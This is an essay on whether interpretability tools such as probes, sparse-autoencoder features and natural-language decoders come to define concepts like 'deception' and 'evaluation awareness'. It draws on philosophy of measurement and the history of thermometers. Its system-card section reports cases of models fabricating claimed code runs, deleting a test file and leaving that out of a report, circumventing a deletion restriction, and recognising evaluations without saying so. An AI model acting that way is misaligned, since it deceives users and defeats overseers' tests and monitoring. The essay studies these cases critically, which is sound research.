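# Trusting interpretability readouts: how measurement techniques come to fix the meaning of the concepts they measure

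## What is a readout, and what would it mean to trust one?

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers build tools that turn some of a network's internal arithmetic into a score, a label or a sentence, and they name the result with words that people already used about one another, such as "belief", "guilt" or "deception". Such a tool may reveal something that the network represents. It may also change what the word means, so that "deception" comes to stand for a high number on a particular instrument. Other sciences have faced the same problem with thermometers, sleep recordings and intelligence tests.

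### Activations and representations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in stages called layers. A large language model, the kind of network that writes text, first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer takes these lists, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes new lists to the next layer. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats the process.

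An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, and nobody decided what any of them should stand for. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Single units tend to respond to several different kinds of thing, so researchers cannot interpret the entries one at a time. Most tools therefore look for patterns across the whole list.

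An activation carries information about many things but represents only some of them. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about it. The mud on a hiker's boots carries information about the path she took, but she uses her map, not the mud, to find her way. For networks, the weaker condition of carrying information is called decodability. A property is decodable if someone can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers showed that many properties, from grammatical categories to sentence length, were decodable from language networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still warn researchers to think hard about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

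### Scores, labels and sentences

A readout is the number, label or sentence that an instrument or interpretability tool gives about the inside of a system. Three kinds matter most at present.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. Its readout is a score for how closely an activation resembles those that came from, say, dishonest answers. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that is claimed to stand for one concept. Researchers find features in bulk with a sparse autoencoder, then label each one based on the texts on which it is most active. The newest kind of readout is a sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method in which one copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another copy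 learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

Probes, features and decoders differ in when and how a readout gets its name. With a probe, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for something in the network that matches it. With a feature, the pattern comes first and someone names it afterwards. With a decoder, a language model supplies the words, so nobody picks the name.

Ordinary evidence, by contrast, is whatever can be known without the instrument: behaviour, context, and what a person or model says about itself. For a language model, this includes its replies, the commands it ran, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Ordinary evidence is weak when the subject is deception, because a competent deceiver looks honest, and this weakness explains much of the appeal of readouts.

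### Reliability, validity and meaning

Asking whether we can trust a readout combines questions that have different answers. Suppose a court clerk counts how often each witness says "um" and calls the total a dishonesty score.

Two clerks with the same recording will get nearly the same total, so the score is reliable. A fixed probe applied to the same activation will always return the same number, because the calculation is just arithmetic. Its reliability is better tested by changing things that should make no difference, such as rewording the prompt, using a neighboring token, or training a fresh probe on new examples of the same property.

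Validity is a separate matter, and depends on whether a measure tracks the property it is named after. A count of "ums" meant to detect lying may well track nervousness instead. Recounting them carefully would not reveal this, so someone would have to compare the scores with cases where they know from other evidence who lied.

If courts use the score for thirty years, lawyers may come to use "dishonest" to mean a total above twelve. Nobody could then object that the score is an invalid measure of dishonesty, because the score would define the word. Whether the witness lied would matter as much as before, but lawyers could no longer use "dishonest" to ask about it. So besides asking whether a tool is reliable and valid, we have to ask what its label now means.

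### A high deception score on an honest-looking transcript

From here on, this report uses one imagined example. A developer trains a probe on activations from honest and dishonest answers, labels its output "deception", and runs it on a customer-service conversation. A customer asks whether her ticket is refundable. The model replies that it is not, quotes the fare rules correctly and gives her the address of the complaints desk. Its written reasoning matches its answer. The probe's output is 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

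Perhaps the model is deceiving her. It may have found an exception in the rules and left it out, so the transcript looks honest only because the reader does not know what is missing. The developer built the probe for cases like this.

The probe may instead be wrong. If the dishonest answers in its training examples often happened to involve money and bad news, it may have learned to respond to those topics, both of which appear in this conversation.

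The other possibility is that "deception" has come to mean whatever the probe detects. Every score the probe gives is then correct by definition. But the score no longer implies the things that made people care about deception: that the customer now believes something false, that the model intended this, and that it might do the same to the next customer.

Each conclusion calls for a different remedy. A deceptive model needs retraining or withdrawal, a bad probe needs better examples, and a word whose meaning has drifted needs replacing with one that claims less. The score is 0.97 in all three cases. The most worrying mistake is to defend the score by defining deception as whatever the probe detects, and then to treat the model as a liar in the everyday sense.

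Checking the transcript more closely will help, but only to a degree. If we always trust the transcript over the probe, we had no reason to build the probe, but if we never do, we can't discover that the probe is wrong. A workable policy must sometimes favor each, with a reason for trusting a particular readout over particular ordinary evidence.

### Readouts in the system cards of 2026

Until recently, this made little practical difference. The Stanford linguist Potts judged in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that gains in AI safety had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without tracing it to any particular activation.

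That has changed, at least at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that more of a capable model's problem-solving now happens without appearing in its written reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. He adds that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers therefore use readouts where they have the least other evidence, and so where a wrong readout is hardest to catch.

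Developers report the results in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is on general release. To check whether the model had intentions that its written reasoning did not show, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder and a set of transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. Most of the transcripts, and all of the activations that the card discusses, came from an early snapshot of the model rather than the version that customers use.

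In one session, the model, which could not run code, rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, offered two strategies, and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The decoder's sentences at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic filed the case under "fabrication awareness". We can tell that the model fabricated the runs because it could not run code, but the claim that it was aware of doing so depends on the readout. The sentence about never having run the code is a true description of the session, so that information may have been decodable at that point without the model using it to judge its own claim false.

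A second case had less outside support. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a simulated user who had grown dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make her major decisions and pointing her to a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the decoder described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example" and, at another token, as a synthetic conversation under evaluation. Much later, the model mentioned in passing in its written reasoning that the conversation might be a roleplay or a consistency test, which gives the readout some support. But again the description was accurate, since this was a synthetic conversation and Anthropic was evaluating it. A decoder could produce those words from signs of artificial dialogue in the activation, whether or not the model was treating the exchange as a test.

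Anthropic sorted these and similar findings into ten patterns, with names like "knowingly failing a refusal evaluation" and "awareness of wrongdoing", and concluded that none were "indicators of significant misalignment concerns". That may be right, since a model can knowingly break a rule to finish a user's task without having any agenda of its own. But the names are much more alarming than the conclusion. Either the words carry their everyday meaning, and the conclusion needs more argument than the card supplies, or they mean something weaker than a reader will assume. Anthropic used similar language in June, writing in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" that certain reckless actions are transgressive.

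Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited set of partners in April, describes a use of labelled features. During training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and flagged those on which features for deception, distress and other listed concepts were in the top one per cent of activity relative to a comparison set. It then discarded groups of transcripts where a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. High readings on innocent transcripts, as in the refund case, therefore occur in practice, and Anthropic had to check the context to remove them.

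One transcript that survived the filter came from a file-deletion task. A bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead, and while it considered doing so, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic's commentary describes the model as ignoring an implied restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". The tool showed only that a feature with that label was active. Inferring a moral judgement inside the model assumes that the label is right in this context, but a feature that responded to any account of someone getting round an obstacle would have fitted the episode about as well.

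The most developed use of readouts is to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them and then misbehave elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they used their decoder in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". They checked these findings with other methods. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, test recognition measured this way exceeded five per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model almost never mentioned a test.

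In simulated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic graded a decoder sentence from the start of each of the model's turns, along with the model's own text, for signs that the model took the situation to be a test. After Anthropic removed conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness, spoken or unspoken, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed some, mostly unspoken. The same procedure found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, or roughly 0.3%. This comparison is very useful because a decoder that described everything as a test would have described the coding sessions that way too. It is imperfect because the staged audits involve high drama and high stakes while ordinary coding does not, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rate of spurious findings could be higher in real situations where more is at stake.

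Anthropic also concedes that the decoder may make up details, but it treats a concept's recurrence across tokens as "solid evidence" that the model represents it. It relied on this principle in a case where the model was told to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. The model deleted a test file that its fix had broken and did not mention the deletion in its report. The decoder produced sentences about a grader on about a tenth of the tokens, but no sparse autoencoder feature indicated one. Anthropic trusted the decoder's output, partly because of the repetition, and suspected, perhaps correctly, that its set of features was too small to include the right one. But repetition is evidence that the decoder is consistent, and a decoder that tended to mention graders whatever the model was representing would produce such sentences just as often.

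Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness by comparing activations on prompts that did and did not announce a test. The probe's scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with the decoder's results. Anthropic sensibly put more confidence in the transcripts that both tools flagged, but that leaves open how to classify those that only one flagged. The card defines latent evaluation awareness as the condition in which "white-box methods suggest the model thinks it's in an evaluation" (white-box methods are tools that look inside the network). In this definition, "thinks" refers to something beyond the tools' output, and "suggest" leaves room for the tools to be wrong about it. The reported percentages, however, count a turn as latent when the decoder's sentence indicated a test. If Anthropic had used the probe instead, it would have counted a different set of turns under the same name,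 and the definition gives no way to choose between the two sets.

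## Does a measuring procedure define what it measures?

Operationalism holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. When Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, its decoder and its probe often flagged different turns. On the operationalist view, the two tools measure different things because they follow different procedures, so there is no need to ask which was right, and the only mistake was to use one name for both.

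### Length by ruler and length by light

The physicist Percy Bridgman (1927) gave the classic statement of operationalism in *The Logic of Modern Physics*. He had a practical reason to worry about measurement because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures in his Harvard laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He also drew a lesson from Einstein, who specified a procedure, using light signals, for finding out whether two distant events happen at the same time. Physicists had assumed the answer was the same for every observer, but it turned out to depend on how the observer moves. Bridgman thought that physicists could have foreseen this possibility if they had asked for the procedure first.

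His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We know what a physical concept means if we can apply it to any particular case.
2. To apply it, we carry out a measuring procedure.
3. Someone who can carry out the procedure needs to know nothing further.

Conclusion: a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations", and a different set of operations gives a different concept.

Bridgman's main example was length. A builder measures a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting. A surveyor measures a large piece of land by measuring a short base line with a tape, sighting a distant point from each end, and calculating the distance. If the base line is 100 metres and the angles at its ends are 80° and 85°, the third angle must be 15°, and the distance from the 80° end to the point is 100 × sin 85° ÷ sin 15°, or about 385 metres. Nobody has laid a rod along that distance, so the figure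 depends on assuming that light travels in straight lines and that triangles made of light beams obey Euclid's geometry. The mathematician Gauss partly checked this by measuring the angles of a large triangle, which added up to 180° within experimental error. But Bridgman noted that nobody had checked the sides of such a triangle with a metre stick.

Bridgman concluded that the surveyor has replaced a "tactual" concept of length with an "optical" one, and that strictly each should have its own name. We use a single name because nobody has found a numerical difference where both procedures are possible. Bridgman considered this a convenience that we might have to give up if more accurate measurements revealed a difference.

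One way to measure the length of a moving tram is to climb aboard with a metre stick. Another is to station people with synchronised clocks along the road, have them mark where the two ends of the tram are at the same moment, and measure between the marks. The results agree when the tram is stationary. At speeds near that of light, physicists expect the marks on the road to give a shorter length, while the stick on board gives the same length as before. These results would contradict each other if both procedures measured the same quantity. Bridgman avoids the contradiction by treating them as measurements of two different quantities.

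His discussion of the electron shows a subtler danger. Physicists had calculated its diameter as about a ten-trillionth of a centimetre by putting experimental data into the equations of electrodynamics. They didn't know whether those equations held at such a small scale, and finding out would require measuring lengths at that scale. But if such lengths can only be calculated from the equations, the results can't be used to test the equations. A measurement that assumes a theory is not evidence for it, even if the result looks like any other length.

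### Endless concepts and infallible instruments

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would fragment science by endlessly multiplying its concepts, since every new instrument would bring a new concept of length or temperature. The law relating a pendulum's length to the time of its swing would become as many laws as there are ways of measuring a pendulum. Hempel thought that science aims at a simple, unified account of nature, and that scientists need to be free to revise their measuring procedures as they discover new laws.

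A more serious objection is that, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, a procedure that defines a quantity is automatically a valid way of measuring it. An operationalist can still reject a reading because someone misread the tape measure, since that person did not follow the procedure. But an operationalist cannot say that someone followed the procedure perfectly and got the wrong answer.

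The strict view that a measuring procedure defines what it measures makes some ordinary scientific practice hard to understand. Bridgman himself says to correct a measuring rod for its temperature. The natural reason is that a warm rod expands, and so gives the wrong length for a table that has not changed. On the strict view, though, the uncorrected procedure was never wrong, and physicists who added the correction began measuring a different quantity.

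Operationalists can reply that procedures can be checked against one another. Two procedures may share a name as long as they agree wherever both can be used, which limits the number of names. If they disagree, at least one must lose the name, so "error" can be defined in terms of procedures alone. Bridgman suggested that when physicists call something unobservable real, they mean that there are several independent procedures for measuring it. He judged that stress inside a solid body met this standard but the electric field did not, because it only ever showed up through the force and charge that defined it.

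In the 1950s, psychologists similarly came to see definitions based on measuring procedures as provisional tools. Edward Tolman had earlier defined hunger in his rats as the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. If that definition were final, a rat that had gone a day without food would be hungry even if it were too ill to eat. On the later psychologists' view, such a case is a reason to improve the definition.

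The essay *Operationism again* raises a good objection to the appeal to agreement. A thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure round their belly might both read 37, but the match would mean nothing unless some underlying concept related the two procedures. Agreement over many cases is better evidence than a single match, but it does not remove the problem. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores rise together, though they measure different things. To know which agreements matter, we need some idea of the quantity beyond the procedures, which the strict doctrine rules out.

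Bridgman gave up the strict doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him admitting in 1938 that his statement about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now said that someone must know the conditions under which he would use a term to know what he meant by it. At a conference in 1953 he complained that he had "created a Frankenstein", and described his view as little more than a conviction that it is better to analyse science into activities than into objects. He also counted pencil-and-paper calculation as an operation.

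These retreats made Bridgman's position more plausible but less informative. The physicist Henry Margenau observed that operationalism is trivial if thinking and calculating count as operations, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record* that the original claim "cannot be taken literally", and that nobody had found an equally explicit replacement. The requirement worth keeping is that anyone who uses a word in a new domain should say how they would apply it there, and not assume that it still means the same thing.

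### Criteria and symptoms

A procedure can begin as evidence that a word applies and later become the word's definition, whereas operationalism treats the link between word and procedure as permanent. Ludwig Wittgenstein described how this change happens in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s.

Wittgenstein distinguished two ways of answering the question "How do you know?" Suppose that doctors define angina, an old name for a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. If a doctor says that a man has angina because she found the bacillus, she gives a criterion, which settles by definition that the word applies. If she says he has angina because his throat is inflamed, she gives a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany the criterion. The statement that anyone with this inflammation caused by the bacillus has angina is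 therefore a definition, while the statement that anyone with an inflamed throat has angina is a hypothesis that a single patient could refute.

The question "How does one know?" does not reveal whether an answer to it gives a criterion, which defines the thing, or only evidence for it. Hertzberg, in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, observes that people who ask it are typically after evidence. Wittgenstein thought that people, if pressed to say which they had given, could in most cases only decide on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever settling which signs define them, and he did not think this had to be a fault. He added that we are easily persuaded to define a word by something that used to be a symptom, his term for mere evidence.

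This gives an exact form to the claim that a technique "comes to fix" the meaning of a word:

1. People apply a word on the basis of some criterion.
2. They discover that a technique gives a positive result when the criterion is met, so the result becomes a symptom.
3. They start to apply the word whenever the result is positive, even where the old criterion is not met, and treat this as settling the matter.

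Conclusion: the technique now supplies the criterion, and the old criterion is at best a symptom.

During this change, a sentence such as "everyone with a positive result has the disease" can turn from a hypothesis into a definition, which no patient's case could refute, without any change in wording. People may still cite the early studies to support it, but those studies showed only that positive results occurred alongside the old criterion. They gave no reason to say that a patient who doesn't meet that criterion has the disease.

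Wittgenstein's example of unconscious toothache shows how a new definition can be mistaken for a discovery. Suppose dentists find it useful to say that someone with a decayed tooth and no pain has toothache without knowing it. Wittgenstein had no objection to this usage, because anyone can restate it in the old words by saying that the tooth is decayed but does not hurt. But "unconscious toothache" sounds as if dentists had found pains that nobody feels. "Latent evaluation awareness" can mislead in the same way if it only means that a readout was positive.

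### Gold, water and the causal account

There is a quite different way to understand a change of test. Perhaps the new test is simply better at detecting what people were talking about all along. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended an account of meaning in the 1970s that makes sense of this. Philosophers call it the causal account of reference, because on it what a word refers to depends on a causal history that links today's speakers to the things to which people first applied it. Putnam's version, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, goes roughly like this:

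1. People attach a word such as "gold" to samples around them, and intend it to cover whatever is the same kind of stuff.
2. Being the same kind of stuff is a matter of underlying structure, which the speakers may know nothing about.
3. Their tests for gold help them to pick out the stuff, and are not what they mean by the word.

Conclusion: every test for gold can change while the word keeps its subject, and something can pass every current test without being gold.

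A piece of metal might have passed every test for gold available to Archimedes, even though a modern laboratory could tell it apart from gold. Putnam thinks that Archimedes would have been wrong to call this metal gold, and that we can say so using the best theory available. If "gold" meant whatever passed the tests of the day, Archimedes would have been right to call it gold, and we would also be right to say that it isn't.

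Putnam's better argument is that Archimedes' tests for gold were open to correction by his own standards, not just ours. We could have done experiments in front of him. Some pieces of what he called gold might have separated into two metals when melted, or vaporised at a different temperature from the rest. He could have seen that they behaved differently without knowing modern chemistry, and concluded that they might not be gold.

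The word "water" works the same way. Putnam (1973) imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A traveller from Earth in 1750 might have called it water, and no chemist of the time could have corrected her. On his view she would still have been wrong, because her word already referred to the stuff on Earth, which is H2O. He also noted that most people learn such words without learning how to recognise what they name. A child can wonder whether a ring is really gold and leave the testing to a jeweller. If the meaning of "gold" were the jeweller's test, the child would not yet understand the word.

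Putnam quotes with approval Kripke's point that a description can fix what a name refers to without becoming synonymous with the name. We might teach someone the word "water" by pointing at the liquid in a glass, but we don't use the word to mean "the liquid in this glass". A measuring procedure could work the same way, by directing attention to something that further research can then describe better.

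The causal account allows a second reading of the angina example. Suppose doctors once diagnosed angina from inflamed throats and later from the bacillus. They may have swapped one definition for another, as Wittgenstein suggests, or discovered what the disease had been all along. If they say that an earlier patient with a sore throat and no bacillus was misdiagnosed, that suggests a discovery, because they are treating "angina" as having always referred to the same disease. Putnam had earlier argued along similar lines against the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in a dispute about whether dream research had changed the meaning of "dreaming".

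### Weeds

The causal account works only if the samples have something in common for the word to refer to. Putnam argues, in work reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, that explaining "water" by pointing at a glass presupposes that the liquid in it bears the right relation of sameness to other samples. In *Is Semantics Possible*, Putnam (1970) describes words like "gold" and "lemon" as names for classes whose usual features are "held together" by deep-lying mechanisms. He contrasts them with "bachelor", which has an explicit definition, and "hunter", which just means one who hunts.

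"Weed" has no such mechanism behind it. Dandelions, nettles and bindweed are weeds because they grow where gardeners don't want them, and a poppy can be a weed in a wheat field but not in the garden next door. If a botanist discovered that nearly all the plants people call weeds share some enzyme, nobody would conclude that a prize rose with the enzyme had been a weed all along.

Suppose a town council gives its gardeners a scanner that beeps at any of forty listed species. At first they treat a beep as a hint. Ten years later, new gardeners learn the word "weed" from the scanner, and when it beeps at poppies that someone sowed on purpose, they dig them up. No hidden structure keeps the word's meaning fixed, so if the gardeners stop asking what anybody wants to grow, "weed" will come to mean a plant on the council's list.

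So the causal account offers protection only if there is a kind to find, which is a question of fact. "Deception" could turn out to be more like "weed" than like "gold". Two answers might both count as deceptive because of what the model was trying to get someone to believe, yet have nothing in common inside the model. Even if the dishonest answers in a probe's training set share an internal pattern, they may share several, and labelling them "dishonest" does not settle which pattern the word refers to.

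### Operations as one part of a meaning

Hasok Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on operationalism, takes a position between Bridgman's early view and its critics. In his view, a word's meaning covers all the ways people use it, and measuring is only one of them. A measuring procedure therefore gives part of a concept's meaning, and the other parts can show whether the procedure is a good one. This means a procedure can mismeasure its concept, which strict operationalism had ruled out. Psychologists had this possibility in mind when they began to discuss construct validity.

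Chang's best example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to measure the temperatures in his kilns in the eighteenth century. Ordinary thermometers could not be used because mercury boils and glass melts at those temperatures. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks when it gets very hot, assumed that it shrinks in proportion to the temperature, and made a scale that started at red heat. He later converted it to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, whose measurable range overlapped with both the mercury scale and his own. The conversion put his air furnace at 21,877°F.

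A strict operationalist would have to accept Wedgwood's original scale as a correct measure of its own quantity. But the chemist John Daniell showed, without needing a rival thermometer, that the converted figures could not be right as temperatures. They put the melting point of silver four and a half times higher than a red heat visible in daylight. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red, and neither the extra fuel nor the stronger draught needed to melt them could account for such a leap. Silver melts at about 1,763°F. Heating and melting are also operations, though not measurements, and they gave "temperature" enough meaning in the kiln for people to see that a measurement had gone wrong.

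Chang's view also applies to weeds, which have no common structure. What gardeners sow, water, dig up and complain about can show that a scanner has misidentified a plant as a weed. For a word like "deception", the corresponding activities might include checking what the customer in the refund case now believes, or whether the model acts differently when it has nothing to gain.

The weakness of Chang's position is that these other uses can change too, and his account does not guarantee that any independent use will survive. Once the gardeners dig up only what the scanner beeps at, their digging always agrees with the scanner and can no longer serve as a check on it.

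### When has a technique become the definition?

A technique has become the definition of a word when its users no longer count anything as evidence that the technique is wrong. This can be harmless. *Measure for measure* (2010) discusses Wittgenstein's remark that one can say neither that the standard metre bar in Paris is one metre long nor that it is not. While the bar served as the standard, measuring it against itself could not have revealed an error. Scientists later replaced it with a standard based on light, which was more stable and easier to reproduce, so a community can have good reasons to drop a definition without finding it false.

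The test is whether users can describe a case in which they followed the procedure correctly and still got a wrong result. Faults in carrying out the procedure don't count, since everyone agrees that a cracked thermometer or a corrupted file can give a bad reading. If users have never overruled a technique, that doesn't show that the technique defines what it measures, because a very accurate one would rarely need overruling. We need to know whether they would accept any evidence against it.

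People may be mistaken about whether they treat a score as a symptom of a concept (evidence for it) or as a criterion (what defines it). Someone can sincerely call a score "just an indicator" and then explain away every case that counts against it. Bridgman rightly held in 1927 that people's use of a term is a better guide to its meaning than their own account of it. We can check what a technique's users did in past cases where it disagreed with other evidence. The researchers who built a tool may still treat its readout as a symptom while the people who receive their reports treat it as a criterion.

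In the refund case, the developer might agree in advance that the probe is wrong if it also gives scores near 0.97 to refund answers that people have checked in full and found honest. "Deception" would then still mean something that the probe could get wrong. If the developer instead says that every such answer must contain unusually well-hidden deception, the probe's score has become the definition of deception.

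## How did thermometers come to decide what temperature is?

People judged heat by touch long before they had instruments, but they now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. The meaning of "temperature" came to depend on a measurement technique, and hardly anyone regrets the change. Hasok Chang reconstructs how this happened in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He asks how anyone could tell that a thermometer was right before there was a trustworthy one to check it against.

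### The lukewarm bowl

If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Well-stirred water in one bowl has one temperature, so you can tell without an instrument that at least one of these sensations is misleading.

The earliest heat instruments, called thermoscopes, were tubes without numbers in which a fluid rose as it expanded and fell as it shrank. People had reason to trust them because the fluid rose when they moved the instrument from things that felt cold to things that felt hot. A steady level alone would not have been enough, since a line painted on a stick is just as steady. After checking thermoscopes against touch, people used them to correct touch.

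This is less circular than it sounds, because the bowl experiment shows that a hand misjudges heat when it has just come from somewhere much hotter or colder. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter even though a thermoscope reads warmer in summer. Visitors walk in from sunshine or from frost, so there was reason to distrust touch in caves even without the thermoscope.

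Chang calls this attitude the "principle of respect", according to NYU lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature*. People treat sensation as the earlier standard but don't give it unconditional authority. The later standard may contradict sensation in places if the two agree sufficiently overall. Chang doesn't specify how much agreement is sufficient. He says the word "sufficient" signals an intent to respect the earlier standard as far as is plausible.

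### Boiling water and melting butter

A thermoscope shows only that one thing is hotter than another. To put numbers on the tube, its maker needs fixed points, which are conditions that always occur at the same temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman used his own standards. Early proposals included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the most severe winter cold. A thermoscope was enough to rule out some of these, because its fluid should return to the same mark every time it measures a true fixed point.

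The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that the temperature of boiling water depended on how it boiled. He spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. The French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that ordinary water boiled at about 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish, who chaired a Royal Society committee on thermometers from 1776, recommended exposing the thermometer only to the steam, which stayed close to 100°C even above overheated water. A century later, John Aitken showed that the temperature of steam can vary too, because in dust-free air it can cool below its usual condensing point without condensing.

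The two fixed points were therefore stable because ordinary water contains air and ordinary air contains dust, which nobody had planned. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, quotes Chang's remark that fixed points which do not occur naturally "must be manufactured". For the boiling point, scientists did this by learning which vessels, pressures and thermometer positions gave a repeatable result. They did not make the boiling point up, since they could not have succeeded if no arrangement had been repeatable.

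### Mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44

Suppose an instrument maker fills one tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. She marks the level in each at the freezing point as 0 and at the boiling point as 100, and divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. Put side by side in the same bath, the three thermometers give these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
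| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because the maker set them to, so their agreement there isn't evidence of anything. Everywhere else their readings differ, by as much as 24 degrees, even though all three tubes may be perfectly made.

An operationalist would say that the tubes measure three different quantities. Changing the liquid can change whether two intervals are equal, which changing the unit, as from metres to yards, never does. By mercury, the step from freezing to the middle of the table equals the step from there to boiling, but by alcohol the steps are 44 and 56 degrees. We therefore can't choose a liquid as freely as we choose a unit. We might instead choose the liquid that makes the laws of heat simplest, but nobody could yet state those laws without using a thermometer. Anyone who thinks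 that temperature is a real property, with one value in each situation, has to conclude that at least two of the tubes are wrong.

Chang calls the difficulty of finding out which ones the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). NYU's notes set it out roughly like this:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
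3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y.
4. To test that law, we would have to know the values of X as well as Y.

Conclusion: we need the law to check the thermometer, and a thermometer to check the law.

Mercury halfway up the scale indicates 50° if mercury expands evenly. To check this, we would heat the mercury to 50° and see whether the column reaches halfway, but we can't tell when the mercury has reached 50°.

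### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc thought he could produce a known temperature without a thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach a temperature halfway between the two, and that the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to that halfway point. His scale had 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, so the correct reading was 40. Mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

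The method assumes that water has a constant specific heat, meaning that warming it by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Suppose instead that a given amount of water needs 1 unit of heat per degree below 50° and 1.1 units per degree above. The hot water would then release 55 units in cooling from 100° to 50°, while the cold water would need only 50 units to warm from 0° to 50°. The mixture would settle at just over 52°, and a thermometer that read 50° in it would be wrong.

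De Luc couldn't check the assumption without measuring how much heat raises water by one degree, which requires a thermometer. The chemist John Dalton argued that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, because mixing reduces the water's volume and therefore its capacity for heat. The mineralogist René-Just Haüy, relying on a rival theory, argued that they were colder. If Haüy was right and the true temperature of the halfway mixture was near 34, alcohol was the best thermometer.

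By 1848 physicists had abandoned this approach. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* that variations in specific heat rule out a thermometer that rises equally for equal additions of heat, though such a thermometer might seem perfect. Redrawing the scale wouldn't help, because it changes the size of the degrees for every substance alike. If the specific heats of water and iron vary differently, no scale can make both constant.

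Others tried to settle the matter by theory. Gay-Lussac and Dalton had found that all gases expand by about the same fraction when warmed by the same amount, which suggested that gases were simpler than liquids. In 1821 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a proof that gases expand evenly. He took heat to be a material fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. If ρ is the density of a gas and c the amount of free caloric in each molecule, he argued, its pressure is proportional to ρ²c² and its temperature to ρc². Pressure is then proportional to density times temperature, so at constant pressure the volume of the gas rises in proportion to its temperature. But the argument depended on its assumptions about caloric, and nobody could measure how much caloric a molecule held. Physicists later abandoned caloric, though they still accept Laplace's conclusion for an ideal gas.

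### Regnault's demand that thermometers agree with their own kind

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set aside the question of which thermometer gave the true temperature and tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Chang calls this agreement comparability.

Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended partly on the glass that held the mercury. When an air thermometer read 350°, a mercury thermometer made with crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5° and one made with ordinary glass read 354°. Glass expands when heated too, and some kinds expand more than others.

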